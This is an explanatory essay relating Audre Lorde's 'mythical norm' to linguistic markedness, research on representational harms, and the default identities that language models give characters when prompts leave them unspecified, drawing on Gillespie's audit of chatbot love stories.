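# Audre Lorde's "Mythical Norm" and the Default Identity in Machine-Generated Text

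## What did Audre Lorde mean by the "mythical norm"?

The mythical norm is the identity that a society treats as standard, so that everyone else counts as different. Audre Lorde coined the term in *Age, Race, Class, and Sex* (1984), where she described the norm in the United States as white, thin, male, young, heterosexual, Christian and financially secure. She was writing about how people deal with difference, especially women who had organized together and kept discovering that their experiences differed. The idea also bears on how computer programs portray people in the text they generate. A program asked for a story about a doctor has to give the doctor an identity, even when the user hasn't specified one.

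Lorde (1934–1992) was a Black American poet, essayist and activist. Lester Olson, a scholar of rhetoric who has published several essays on her life and legacy, listed her poetry first and her public advocacy second when he explained in The Feminist Wire (2014) why people commemorate her. The mythical norm comes from her advocacy, specifically a speech she gave on April 3, 1980, at Amherst College in Massachusetts. She included it in *Sister Outsider*, her 1984 collection of essays and speeches, under the full title "Age, Race, Class, and Sex: Women Redefining Difference". In the printed text she introduces herself as a Black lesbian feminist and socialist, a mother of two, half of an interracial couple, and forty-nine years old. She was forty-six at Amherst, so she evidently revised the text for the book. She adds that, as such a person, she usually finds herself in some group that other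 people consider deviant or inferior.

### The passage and its claims

Lorde introduces the mythical norm after an argument about economics. An economy run for profit needs outsiders as surplus people, she argues, and so it trains everyone to respond to difference with fear. People ignore a difference if they can. If they cannot, they copy it when they think it dominant or destroy it when they think it subordinate. They have no practice in relating across differences as equals. The passage on the norm is only a few sentences long, but it contains several separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

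Lorde defines the norm by seven attributes together, so a person who has only six of them still falls short. She limits the list to America and says the norm is "usually" defined this way, which allows for other lists in other places. Even for America, the list omits disability, citizenship, education and native language, and she gives no argument for stopping at seven. Her list of prejudices (racism, sexism, ageism, heterosexism, elitism, classism) covers five of the attributes but has no word for those related to thinness or Christianity, and she says almost nothing more about either.

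Lorde also claims that the "trappings of power" reside with the norm. This means that people who fit the norm have advantages, not just that they are common or that others picture them first. The claim can hold even though most young, thin, white men are not powerful. Youth is harder to explain, since older Americans hold more of the country's money and offices. But Lorde describes a society whose younger members regard the old as contemptible, suspect or surplus, which suggests that she saw youth more as a standard of worth than as a source of wealth.

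Lorde also makes a psychological claim, that the norm sits "on the edge of consciousness" and that each of us knows in our hearts "that is not me". This cannot be literally true of everyone, because some people do have all seven attributes. She may have meant "us" to refer to the people in the room or to people outside the norm in general, but she does not say which.

Lorde spends most of the speech arguing that people outside the norm often pick out one way they differ from it and treat that as the main cause of all oppression. They forget other differences, including ones over which they may be mistreating someone else. Her main example is white women in the women's movement of the time, who focused on their oppression as women and ignored differences of race, sexuality, class and age. She says the word "sisterhood" implied that women all had the same experience, when they did not.

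Lorde gives the example of a women's magazine collective that decided to print only prose in one issue because it considered poetry less rigorous. She answers that poetry is the cheapest art. A woman can write it between shifts, on the subway, on scraps of paper, while a novel takes a typewriter and a lot of time, so the collective had made a decision about class without noticing. Lorde also describes white teachers who told her that the literature of women of color was too "different" for their courses, yet had no trouble with Molière, Dostoyevsky or Aristophanes.

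Lorde finds the same habit in her own communities. She argues that Black people under pressure from racism often confuse the need for unity with a need to be all alike, and that some heterosexual Black women dismissed lesbianism as a white woman's problem. She was a participant who chose these observations to persuade, so they illustrate the habit but don't establish how widespread it was.

### How many people fit the norm?

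Lorde never explains the word "mythical". One plausible reading is that hardly anybody matches the whole description, which can be roughly checked against current figures for American adults. Three of the attributes need a cut-off. "Young" here means aged 18 to 29. "Thin" means a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) below 25, where health agencies start classifying adults as overweight. "Financially secure" means reporting at least "doing okay" financially.

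*Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) reports that 40.3% of adults aged 20 and older had obesity and another 32.1% were overweight, based on measurements from August 2021 to August 2023. The remaining 27.6% includes everyone of ordinary weight, so counting the whole group as thin is generous. The Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being* reports that 73% of adults were doing okay financially or living comfortably in October 2025. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.* puts the share who identified as heterosexual in 2025 at 86%, with 5% giving no answer.

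Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026) found that 40% of adults are Protestant and 21% are Catholic. The total of 61% may leave out some smaller Christian groups, but it is close to the 62% Christian that Baptist News Global reported from Pew's 2025 surveys. The remaining three shares are round numbers based on census counts, accurate to within a point or two: 60% of adults are white and not Hispanic, 49% are men, and 20% are aged 18 to 29.

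If the seven attributes were independent of one another, the share of adults with all of them would be the product of the seven shares:

| Attribute | Cut-off | Share of US adults | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White, not Hispanic | 60% | 60% |
| Thin | Body mass index below 25 | 27.6% | 16.6% |
| Male | Men | 49% | 8.1% |
| Young | Aged 18 to 29 | 20% | 1.6% |
| Heterosexual | Identifies as heterosexual | 86% | 1.4% |
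| Christian | Protestant or Catholic | 61% | 0.85% |
| Financially secure | At least "doing okay" | 73% | 0.62% |

The result is about one adult in 160 (0.6%), or roughly 1.7 million of the country's some 270 million adults. Counting only the 34% who told the Federal Reserve they were "living comfortably" lowers the share to 0.29%. Extending "young" to age 34, which takes in about 29% of adults, raises it to about 0.9%.

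But the attributes are not independent, so the product is only an illustration. Young adults are worse off than older adults, with 63% of those aged 18 to 29 at least doing okay, compared with 83% of those aged 60 and over. They are also less likely to be heterosexual. Gallup found that 23% of adults under 30 identify as LGBTQ+, so at most 77% are heterosexual. Using these two figures for young adults instead of those for all adults lowers the estimate from 0.62% to about 0.48%. Other correlations would raise it. White adults are better off than average (79% at least doing okay), and men are less likely than women to identify as LGBTQ+. The true share could be higher or lower than the estimate.

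There is a firmer result that does not need independence at all. Everyone who has all seven attributes has the rarest one, so the joint share cannot exceed the smallest single share, which is the 20% who are young. The limit can come down further, because everyone who fits is both young and financially secure, and that pair makes up 0.20 × 0.63, or 12.6% of adults. So with these cut-offs at least 87% of American adults fall outside the norm, however the attributes go together. (The same sum for 1980 would give a larger share, since the adult population was then younger, thinner, whiter and more Christian.)

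The table also shows that Lorde's norm is a standard, not an average. Among American adults, thin people, men and young people are each a minority. Combining the most common value on each line gives a white, heterosexual, Christian woman over thirty who is doing okay financially and is overweight.

### Beauvoir and Goffman

Other writers had described a standard person before Lorde did. The French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir (1949), in *The Second Sex*, argued that the words "masculine" and "feminine" look like a matched pair only on legal forms. In practice man is both the positive and the neutral term, as when people use "man" to mean human beings in general, and woman is the departure from it. Her comparison is with geometry: the ancients had an absolute vertical and defined the oblique by reference to it, and in the same way there is "an absolute human type, the masculine". A man would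 never begin a book by explaining that he is a man, she observes, whereas she has to begin hers by saying that she is a woman. (Linguists call the category that can go without saying "unmarked".)

De Beauvoir also argues, as Lorde does not, that most people labeled outsiders can return the label. A traveler who thinks of foreigners as strangers finds, once abroad, that he is the stranger. She sees no such exchange between men and women, since women too accept the man's position as the reference point. She explains this partly by the fact that women live scattered among men, tied to fathers and husbands, so that white women side with white men and middle-class women with men of their class. Lorde makes a similar point thirty years later, when she warns that white women are tempted to join the oppressor under the pretense of sharing power. Still, de Beauvoir's standard has one main dimension.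 She compares women with Black Americans, Jews and workers mostly as separate groups, and a person who belongs to two of them at once is hard to place in her scheme.

The sociologist Erving Goffman came closer to Lorde's list. In *Stigma* (1963), a study of how people manage a discredited identity, he wrote that there is in an important sense "only one complete unblushing male in America". Goffman's man is a young, white, heterosexual, Protestant married father who lives in a northern city. He has a college education, a full-time job, good skin, height and weight, and a recent record of doing well at sport. Each of Lorde's seven attributes has some counterpart here, if a full-time job stands in for financial security and good weight for thinness. Goffman thought that a man who fails on any count is likely to feel unworthy or incomplete, at least at moments, which is very close to Lorde's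 "that is not me".

Goffman also distinguished norms that most people meet, such as being able to see or read, from ideals such as good looks, which almost everyone fails to meet at some stage of life. Even when most people meet each norm, he noted, there are so many norms that many people fail at least one, which is the reasoning behind the multiplication above. He held that such values may be "fully entrenched nowhere" and still affect encounters everywhere.

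Lorde and Goffman differ over power. Goffman treats the normal person and the stigmatized person as roles that everybody plays at some point, and he is interested in how they get through a conversation without embarrassment. Lorde uses the norm to identify where power lies, and embarrassment is a minor concern by comparison. Goffman also starts with men and asks which of them can feel at ease, so his list presupposes being male, while Lorde's includes it as one of seven items. She cites neither Goffman nor de Beauvoir in the speech, although six months earlier she had spoken in New York at a conference named after de Beauvoir's book.

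### Intersectionality

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made an argument close to Lorde's complaint about people who see only their own difference. Her 1989 paper, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, introduced the term intersectionality for the view that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine into effects that neither produces alone. She developed this view from employment cases that Black women had lost or only partly won.

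In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over seniority-based layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. It would not let the plaintiffs combine the two claims because it thought doing so would create a "super-remedy". By considering sex and race separately, the court failed to recognize harm specific to Black women.

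Crenshaw concludes that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". In her best-known image, a Black woman standing in a road junction may be hit by traffic from one direction or from several at once, and afterwards it can be impossible to say which driver caused the injury. In her account, the harm sometimes resembles what white women experience, sometimes what Black men experience, sometimes both together, and sometimes it is specific to Black women.

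A footnote in the same article comes closest to the mythical norm. Crenshaw points out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" are also combining race and sex. They cannot show race discrimination alone, because white women are unaffected, or sex discrimination alone, because Black men are unaffected. Yet she knew of no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. She argues that courts measure from an implicit norm that is white and male, so Black women seem to combine two departures from it, while white men don't seem to combine anything. Her evidence is a search that found no counterexample, which is weaker than a systematic count of cases. Still, her account of how a norm can operate without anyone stating it is more precise than anything in Lorde's passage.

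Lorde and Crenshaw both hold that people who match a standard don't notice it, and both object when a movement treats its most advantaged members as typical. But Lorde describes the top of the hierarchy and the state of mind of people outside it, whereas Crenshaw describes what happens to people lower down when courts and theorists consider one category at a time. Lorde's seven attributes are easy to turn into a score, with a point off for each one missing. Crenshaw's argument rules out such a score, because adding up separate disadvantages misses whatever arises only in combination. Lorde did not endorse scoring either, and she says that the traps set for Black women and for white women are not the same, but she does not work out how the differences interact.

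### Difference as a resource

Lorde argues in her speech that the differences of race, age and sex are real, and that what separates people is their refusal to recognize them and to examine the distortions that follow. Ignoring a difference is the first of the three bad responses she lists. She wants people to use difference as "a springboard for creative change".

Scholars have generally made this the center of her thought. In Olson's reading, the Amherst speech takes a word that usually implied domination and redefines it as a resource, and Lorde cares more about how people relate across their differences than about the demographic categories themselves. The reference essay *Difference* presents her as the key architect of a theory in which difference is permanent, commonly ignored or suppressed, and capable of producing growth through friction. (The quotation offered there in support,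 an attack on "mere tolerance" of difference, carries a citation to the Amherst speech but comes from "The Master's Tools Will Never Dismantle the Master's House", which grew out of her remarks at the New York conference.)

On this reading of Lorde, a writer who removed every reference to race, age or sexuality from a story would not escape the mythical norm, because readers could still assume the characters fit it. Adding a variety of identities that have no bearing on anyone's life would hardly meet her demand either.

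### Language models and prompts

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Most developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could follow, and the software usually picks one partly at random, so the same request can produce a different text each time. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, such as "Write a short story about a nurse." That prompt states an occupation but leaves out the nurse's race, age, sex, religion, sexuality, weight and income. The model supplies any of these details that appear in the story, and a researcher can count how often it supplies each one by sending the same prompt many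 times.

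## What makes an identity unmarked in language, and when is that a harm?

A story can leave a nurse's race unstated, and readers may still assume one. People assume an unmarked identity and so usually leave it unstated, but they state or explain a marked identity, or treat it as a departure from what they assume. English speakers call the wedding of two men a "gay wedding", but hardly anyone calls the wedding of a man and a woman a "straight wedding". Macrae (2018), reviewing *Taken for Granted* by the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, notes that people also speak of "disabled toilets" and a "working mom", but not of "able-bodied toilets" or a "working dad".

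### Markedness in grammar

The linguists Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson developed the idea of markedness in the 1930s. Trubetzkoy studied pairs of sounds in which one has a feature, or "mark", that the other lacks. For example, d and t are much alike, except that the vocal cords vibrate for d. German speakers use both sounds at the start of a syllable but only t at the end, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound the same. Trubetzkoy treated the sound used in such positions as unmarked, so d is the marked sound in the German pair. In a language with different rules, t could be the marked one.

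Jakobson applied the idea to meaning. The Russian word *oslitsa* means a female donkey, while *osël* can mean a donkey of either sex. But if someone asks whether an animal is an *oslitsa* and hears "No, an *osël*", the answer means that it is male. Waugh (1982), in *Marked and unmarked*, discussed these two readings of an unmarked term as its zero-interpretation (the whole category) and its minus-interpretation (the opposite of the marked term). English "man" long had both readings, and de Beauvoir complained about this when she called man both the positive and the neutral term.

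Jakobson had already suggested that the idea applied beyond grammar, to pairs such as life and death. Waugh extended it to social categories, including male and female, white and black, sighted and blind, and heterosexual and homosexual. The difference between the two readings matters more for these categories than for donkeys. On the zero-interpretation, "a doctor" in a story could be anybody. On the minus-interpretation, the doctor is a man, because a writer who had a woman in mind would have said so. A reader can shift from one reading to the other without noticing, and the text may not show which one the writer intended.

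### Haspelmath's objection

Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, counted twelve senses in which linguists were using "marked" by the end of the twentieth century. A marked word might have an extra ending, be hard to understand, be rare in texts, or describe a situation that is rare in the world. He argued that linguists often used one sense without realizing that the others existed, and concluded that they should replace the term with more specific words, such as "rare".

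Haspelmath would replace markedness with frequency of use as the explanation for most cases in grammar and vocabulary. People shorten expressions they need often and add words to ones they seldom need, so English speakers say "egg" for a chicken's egg and "ostrich egg" for an ostrich's. Frequency also explains why the longer term sometimes refers to women and sometimes to men. English has "priestess" alongside "priest" because men dominate that profession, and "male nurse" alongside "nurse" because women dominate nursing.

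In the Mexican state of Chiapas, speakers of Mayan languages called deer *čih*, and they called sheep "cotton deer" when Europeans brought them. As sheep became more important locally, people dropped the "cotton". In one variety of the Tzeltal language, *čih* on its own now means only sheep, and speakers have to add the word for "wild" to refer to deer.

Haspelmath also discusses a word for people in Maidu, a Native American language of California. *Majdy* means a human being and, in practice, a Maidu, while a white person is a *wolem majdy*. Haspelmath doubts that *majdy* has two meanings. It probably just means "human being", and listeners assume the person is Maidu because a speaker who meant an outsider would have said so. So whether being white is unmarked depends on who is talking and whom they usually talk about.

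On this account, the relevant frequency is how often a word appears in speech and writing, which can differ from how common the thing is in the world. Beetles far outnumber dogs, but people talk about dogs more. They also say "poet" more than "poetess", which Haspelmath attributes to the greater recognition that traditional Western culture gave to men's poetry. That example gives frequency a social cause, which comes close to Lorde's claim that power resides with the norm. The difference between frequency in text and frequency in the world also matters for language models, because they learn from text.

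Haspelmath's objection still allows that, across languages, the more frequent member of a pair tends to have the shorter form and the wider range of uses. But it rules out inferring one sense of "marked" from another. If a story leaves a hero's race unstated, it does not follow that most people share that race, or that the writer thinks it is the best one to have. Haspelmath was writing about grammar and mentions only in passing that sociologists had borrowed the terms, so he does not refute their use of them. But calling whiteness "unmarked" describes a habit of speech without explaining it.

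### Four meanings of "norm"

"Norm" can mean the most frequent case, the ideal, the case people leave unstated, or the prototype, which is the example they picture first. The same case often fits several of these meanings. For example, most American weddings are heterosexual, and people describe them without saying so. But a case can also fit one meaning without fitting the others.

An ideal need not be common. Lorde's list includes thinness, though most American adults are overweight. The unstated case need not be the most common one either. Women slightly outnumber men among American adults, yet English speakers long used "he" for a person of unknown sex. The unstated case also need not be the ideal. A newspaper profile will mention that one senator speaks four languages but not that another speaks only English, although readers probably admire the first senator more. A prototype can also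 be less common than other cases. Americans who try to picture a bird are more likely to think of a robin than a chicken, though there are far more chickens.

Lorde's seven attributes mix these meanings. Heterosexuality is common and usually goes unstated. Youth is less common, and writers often state it by giving a character's age.

The distinction also affects what researchers can conclude from counting characters in generated text, because a count measures only how often each identity appears. A model's frequency default is the identity it produces most often when the prompt doesn't specify one, and this identity may or may not be unmarked. If most nurses in a model's stories were Latina and were described as Latina in the first line of every story, Latina would be both the model's frequency default and a marked identity.

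### Markedness in research on text systems

The idea reached research on language models by several routes. One was *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which warns of "exclusionary norms". A model that reproduces the patterns of human writing also reproduces its categories. If that writing defines a family as a married man and woman with their biological child, the definition denies that other families exist. Another example, from Emily Bender and colleagues, is the phrase "women doctors", used as if a plain "doctor" could not be a woman. This is Waugh's minus-interpretation, though the passage does not use that term.

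*Marked Personas* (2023) applies markedness directly, by comparing the words that models use for marked groups with those they use for a default group. It cites the sociologist Wayne Brekhus, who, according to Haspelmath, borrowed the terms from linguistics. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that models write in standard American English unless a user asks for another dialect, and that this default presents other dialects as "deviant, risky, or disposable". *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) starts from the theory of gender performativity, which holds that people produce gender through repeated speech and conduct. On this view, a language that has words for only some genders limits which ones its speakers find normal or even possible.

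A brief search found no study of generated or classified text that uses Lorde's phrase "mythical norm", but the search was too small to rule one out. The works above rely on other theorists for the idea of a default. For now, it is safer to treat Lorde's passage as a parallel to this research than as a source for it.

### Representational harm

Leaving an identity unstated is often harmless, as when a bus timetable does not mention its passengers' religion. To say when such an omission does harm, researchers needed a concept of harm other than losing money or a job.

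In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished allocational harms from representational ones. A program does allocational harm when it unfairly deprives people of an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan. It does representational harm when its output affects how people see a social group, and so the group's standing. Su Lin Blodgett later listed three forms of representational harm: representing a group less favorably than others, demeaning it, and failing to recognize that it exists. In a 2020 survey of research on bias in language programs, Blodgett and colleagues found that the motivations for the measurements were often unclear. Researchers would report a difference between groups without explaining whom it harmed or how.

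In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to supply the missing explanation for programs that tag pictures with descriptive words. They identified four kinds of representational harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) redefined three of these for generated text and reclassified the other.

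| Harm | Katzman and colleagues, on image tags | Corvi and colleagues, on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a group as natural or fixed, as when a program sorts faces into two genders | A consequence of the three acts below, not an act of its own |
| Stereotyping | Perpetuating an over-general belief, as when a program tags female doctors "nurse" | Presenting a group's members as alike and unlike others, and the shared trait as a sign of real membership |
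| Demeaning | Suggesting that a group deserves less respect, as when a program tags its wedding clothes "costume" | Disempowering a group by presenting it as different, without making the trait a sign of real membership |
| Erasing | Failing to recognize a group or its relevance, as when a program has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah | Disempowering a group by presenting people as more alike than they are, as in a denial that bisexuality is real |

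Katzman and colleagues also discuss the problem of programs labeling people without giving them a chance to say who they are. They class this as a harm to individuals, whereas representational harms, in their sense, affect the standing of a whole group. A pattern of such labeling can still lead to representational harm. For example, a program with no tag for non-binary people mislabels each of them and erases them as a group.

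Corvi and colleagues take their framework from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people do things by speaking. The words "Can you pass the salt?" form a question about ability, but saying them is a request, and one consequence is that someone passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues likewise treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that generated text can perform. The harm is a consequence of these acts, which entrench a hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others.

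This lets a researcher classify a sentence without first proving its effect on anyone. The framework also covers praise. Corvi and colleagues consider it demeaning to say that some group is very brave in the face of adversity, because the remark reduces people to one flattering trait.

Leaving an identity unmarked does harm mostly by erasing it. Katzman and colleagues imagine a program that tags a picture of women marching for the vote with "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate, but they leave out that the marchers were women, which was the reason for the march. In other cases, stating an identity causes harm, because a label can make people more visible and so more vulnerable to violence, surveillance or the loss of a job.

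The remedies therefore conflict. Removing gender tags lets people stay unmarked but can erase groups that need recognition, and adding tags does the reverse. Katzman and colleagues add that labeling groups who usually go unmarked, such as men, can draw attention to their privilege.

It seems to follow that silence about an identity can do harm in two situations. One is when the identity matters to what is happening, as it did for the marchers. The other is when some people can go unlabeled and others never can, as with doctors and "women doctors". A story that mentions nobody's race may fit neither situation.

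### If no single story is wrong

If a user asks for an adventure story and the model writes about a white man, the model hasn't made an error. The prompt didn't specify the hero's race or gender, plenty of adventurers are white men, and the story doesn't misdescribe a real person. A skeptic could add that if one such story is fine, a thousand are fine too.

The usual reply is that the harm lies in the pattern. Katzman and colleagues give the clear example of programs that tend to tag pictures of men with professions and pictures of women with words about appearance. Even if every tag is correct, the difference suggests that men matter for their jobs and women for their looks. So the skeptic's last step fails, because a collection can have a property that none of its members has. Hiring one man is not odd for a company, but filling fifty posts with fifty men may well be.

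A reader can also encounter a pattern in only a few stories. If a model made the hero a white man in 80% of its stories (an invented figure), a reader who asked for five stories would get five white men about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Non-Hispanic white men are about 29% of American adults, and if the heroes followed that share, the same run would happen about once in 500 times (0.29⁵ ≈ 0.002). Neither reader could point to a faulty story. A novelist might have the same habit, but readers can easily turn to other novelists, whereas a popular model writes stories with the same skew for a great many people.

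Still, unevenness alone does not make a pattern harmful. Nearly everyone in a story about the US Senate in 1950 should be a white man. Chien and Danks (2024) argue in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* that a program that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy correctly, and that the description could help in designing better policy. They add that removing it could even hurt these people if they then got loans without the support they needed. Katzman and colleagues also see a danger in forced evenness. If developers made the tags for Black and white football players match, they could hide the part that race plays in the players' lives.

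Corvi and colleagues' definitions apply to individual outputs, so they do not settle the matter. They believe the framework could extend to distributions of outputs but leave that for later work. Under these definitions, a story that simply has a white male hero would probably not count as erasing anyone. The pattern reply is right that harmless stories can add up to something harmful, but whether they do in a given case depends on what the pattern changes.

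### Effects on readers

Corvi and colleagues hold that a program entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as it generates text that reproduces that hierarchy. Effects on people's beliefs and feelings may come then or later. This view makes harm easier to study, but if a user closes the window without reading a demeaning paragraph, it is hard to see what the paragraph has entrenched.

Chien and Danks define a representational harm as a change in how someone thinks or feels about a group, including their own, that could lead to injury of some kind. They reviewed existing definitions and found that nearly all of them relied on observable behavior, such as derogatory language or discrimination, an approach they call behaviorist. They treat behavior only as evidence of the harm. In their example, a program wrongly rates a loan applicant as a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The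 applicant has lost no money but may come away with a lower opinion of themselves.

They have two main arguments for this. The first is that people reason about what they read and compare it with their own experience, so we cannot tell from a count of biased outputs how much anyone's beliefs have changed. The second is that the same behavior can have different causes. Hostility toward a group may come from stress, pressure to conform, or a narrowed sense of what its members can do, and each may call for a different remedy.

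Their approach also explains how the harm described in the pattern reply could occur. A slight drop in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not warrant action, but the same drop across a whole group could change who applies and who gets hired.

States of mind, however, are hard to measure. Chien and Danks list psychological questionnaires that researchers could adapt, including scales for social anxiety, regret over decisions and sense of belonging. But they concede that surveys after every conversation would annoy users and bias their answers. They expect that researchers will often have to infer the mental change from behavior instead.

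Chien and Danks offer mostly indirect evidence. They cite research in which girls who believed they were worse at soccer did worse on soccer tasks, and in which the fear of confirming a stereotype led people to avoid situations. Other studies they cite connect racial stereotypes with stress and neglect of basic needs. These findings make it plausible that stereotypes can hurt people who encounter them, but they come from research on sport, social anxiety and relations between groups, not on reading generated text. Chien and Danks also go through a conversation about soccer with ChatGPT and note the harms that each reply could cause. They infer these possible harms from the replies and don't measure effects on a user.

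In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson showed people image search results for various occupations and varied the share of women in the pictures. This shifted participants' estimates of how many women actually do those jobs. The result supports the pattern reply, because it shows that a skewed set of individually unremarkable pictures can change what people believe about the world. But a page of search results shows many people at once, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a story usually sees one hero at a time.

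## Who appears when a prompt names no identity?

A model writing a story about a nurse can leave out the nurse's religion, weight and savings. Gender is harder to leave out in English because a writer soon needs a pronoun. Most characters also have a first name, which may lead readers to guess a race. When the prompt doesn't specify these details, they depend on the model's training text, how the software picks words from the model's probabilities, and how developers changed the model after that training.

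### How a default arises

Training moves a model's probabilities toward the frequencies of its training text. Resnik (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that a model counts as better at this stage the more closely it matches human writing. His example is the word "nurse", which occurs near "hospital" far more often than near "theater" because of what the word means. It also occurs far more often with "she" and "her", because of who does the job and what society expects of women. Training gives the model no way to distinguish these two facts, so if a prompt mentions a nurse and no gender, "she" starts out as the more likely pronoun.

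Who appears depends largely on the choice of training text. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, note that a model trained on Wikipedia will write text that is more gender-biased than real life, because it models Wikipedia rather than real life. Developers also give some text extra weight. When training GPT-3, an early model, OpenAI weighted Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted more heavily than the general web. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* found that even in general English text, groups with more power, by race, gender and social class, appear more often than subordinate groups, which are relatively invisible.

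A model also learns from what writers leave unstated. Suppose a collection of stories has 80 white doctors and 20 Black doctors, and the writers state the race of 1 white doctor and 15 Black ones. Someone counting race words would find 15 Black doctors for every white one. A model trained on these stories would seldom write "white doctor". It would write "the doctor" and add the kinds of names, families and neighborhoods that the white doctors had. Researchers therefore have to infer the model's default race from indirect clues, of which names are the easiest to count.

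The next step is sampling, in which the software draws each word from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the next word has to be "he", with probability 0.6, or "she", with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At lower temperatures the probability of "he" rises:

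- T = 0.5: 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.69
- T = 0.25: 0.6⁴ ÷ (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 ÷ 0.1552 ≈ 0.84

A mild lean in the training text can therefore become a strong lean in the output, without anyone intending it. Temperatures above 1 weaken the lean, and at a temperature of 2 the probability of "he" falls to about 0.55, but no temperature makes "she" more likely than "he".

The effect is larger when one likely option has many unlikely alternatives. If a model gave the name Sarah a probability of 10% and ninety other names 1% each, a temperature of 0.5 would raise Sarah to about 53%. The choice of name also affects later words. After "Sarah", the probability of "she" is close to one, so a name sampled in the first sentence can settle the character's gender, and the reader's guess about her race, for the whole story.

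Developers then change the probabilities by further training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. This can strengthen, weaken or replace a default. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) scored how favorably models wrote about different groups, and in three versions of GPT-4 the text about "people" scored like the text about women. A model from before this kind of tuning showed a different pattern, but it also differed from the others in other ways. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) studied newer models' animal stories. According to the University of Washington (2026), 57% of the characters had no gender and only 2% were female, perhaps because developers had tuned the models toward neutrality.

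Resnik doubts that such tuning can solve the problem, because the associations remain in the model's internal representations and can come out in other ways. He offers this view for debate. But users see a default identity in the model's output, which tuning can certainly change.

### Gillespie's audit

In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Tarleton Gillespie (2024), who studies media at Microsoft Research, looked for defaults by sending the same prompts repeatedly. He tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and Microsoft's Bing AI in its "balanced" and "creative" modes between March 29 and April 14, 2023, so his results describe products that are now several generations old. He complained that researchers and journalists often ran a prompt once and reported the result as AI's answer on the topic, even though a single result cannot show whether it is typical.

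Gillespie wrote five prompts and sent each one fifty times to each of the four tools. The tools refused 46 times, leaving 954 responses. Of those refusals, 41 came on the only prompt that named a race, which asked for a news report about a fight between a white man and a Black man. The other four prompts left open the identities he was studying.

One prompt asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. Of the 198 stories, one was clearly about a queer couple, fewer than the three that ended with a character dying. Gillespie classed 177 as straight because one character had masculine pronouns and the other feminine ones. He classed another 20 as "presumably straight" because one or both characters had no gendered pronouns, but their first names and the shape of the story resembled those of the straight couples. One of these was about Alex, a software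 engineer, and Lena, a graphic designer, whom the text calls only "they".

Gillespie kept these 20 ambiguous stories separate because merging them with the straight stories would have repeated the assumption he was trying to detect. Alex could be a woman, but most readers would probably take Alex for a man, and Gillespie argues that an ambiguity hardly anyone notices does nothing for the visibility of queer people. Readers can count the 20 either way, and the result barely changes. Only one of the 198 stories is explicitly about a queer couple, and at most 21 could be.

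Gillespie declined to present his counts as statistics, since another two hundred runs might give different results. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a result this lopsided. If 3% of the love stories these tools produced had been queer, there would be a less than 2% chance of finding one or none in a set of 198.

Another prompt asked for a story about two people whose parents object to their marriage and argue with them at a holiday gathering. Again, one story in 200 was clearly queer. In that story, the parents objected because the couple were of the same sex. The straight couples in the other 199 had many kinds of trouble with their parents, but never over sexuality. Stories tend to treat marked identities this way, though a single story is weak evidence.

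The same prompt didn't specify a holiday. Of the 200 stories, 46 didn't name one, and the other 154 all used American secular or Christian holidays: Thanksgiving in 139, Christmas in 12, the Fourth of July in two and Easter in one. None used Eid, Diwali, Passover or Lunar New Year. Gillespie was writing in English from the United States, and he acknowledges that the word "holiday" may have suggested official American ones, so a user elsewhere might have seen a different mix.

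For a prompt about someone who faces discrimination at work and goes home to cook, 195 of the 200 main characters were women. A model's defaults therefore don't simply match Lorde's norm, and they depend on the role as much as on the model. The frequency default here was a woman, but only because the story needed a victim of discrimination. The same tools could have produced a man just as regularly in another role. In the love stories, 41 men and 7 women were software engineers, while 68 women and 5 men were librarians.

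Those love stories match Lorde's norm more closely on money. The prompt asked for jobs without saying what kind, and the tools almost always wrote financially secure characters. Of the 376 jobs mentioned, Gillespie counted only seven that were not white-collar, including a janitor, a carpenter and a firefighter. No character drove for Uber or worked in a factory.

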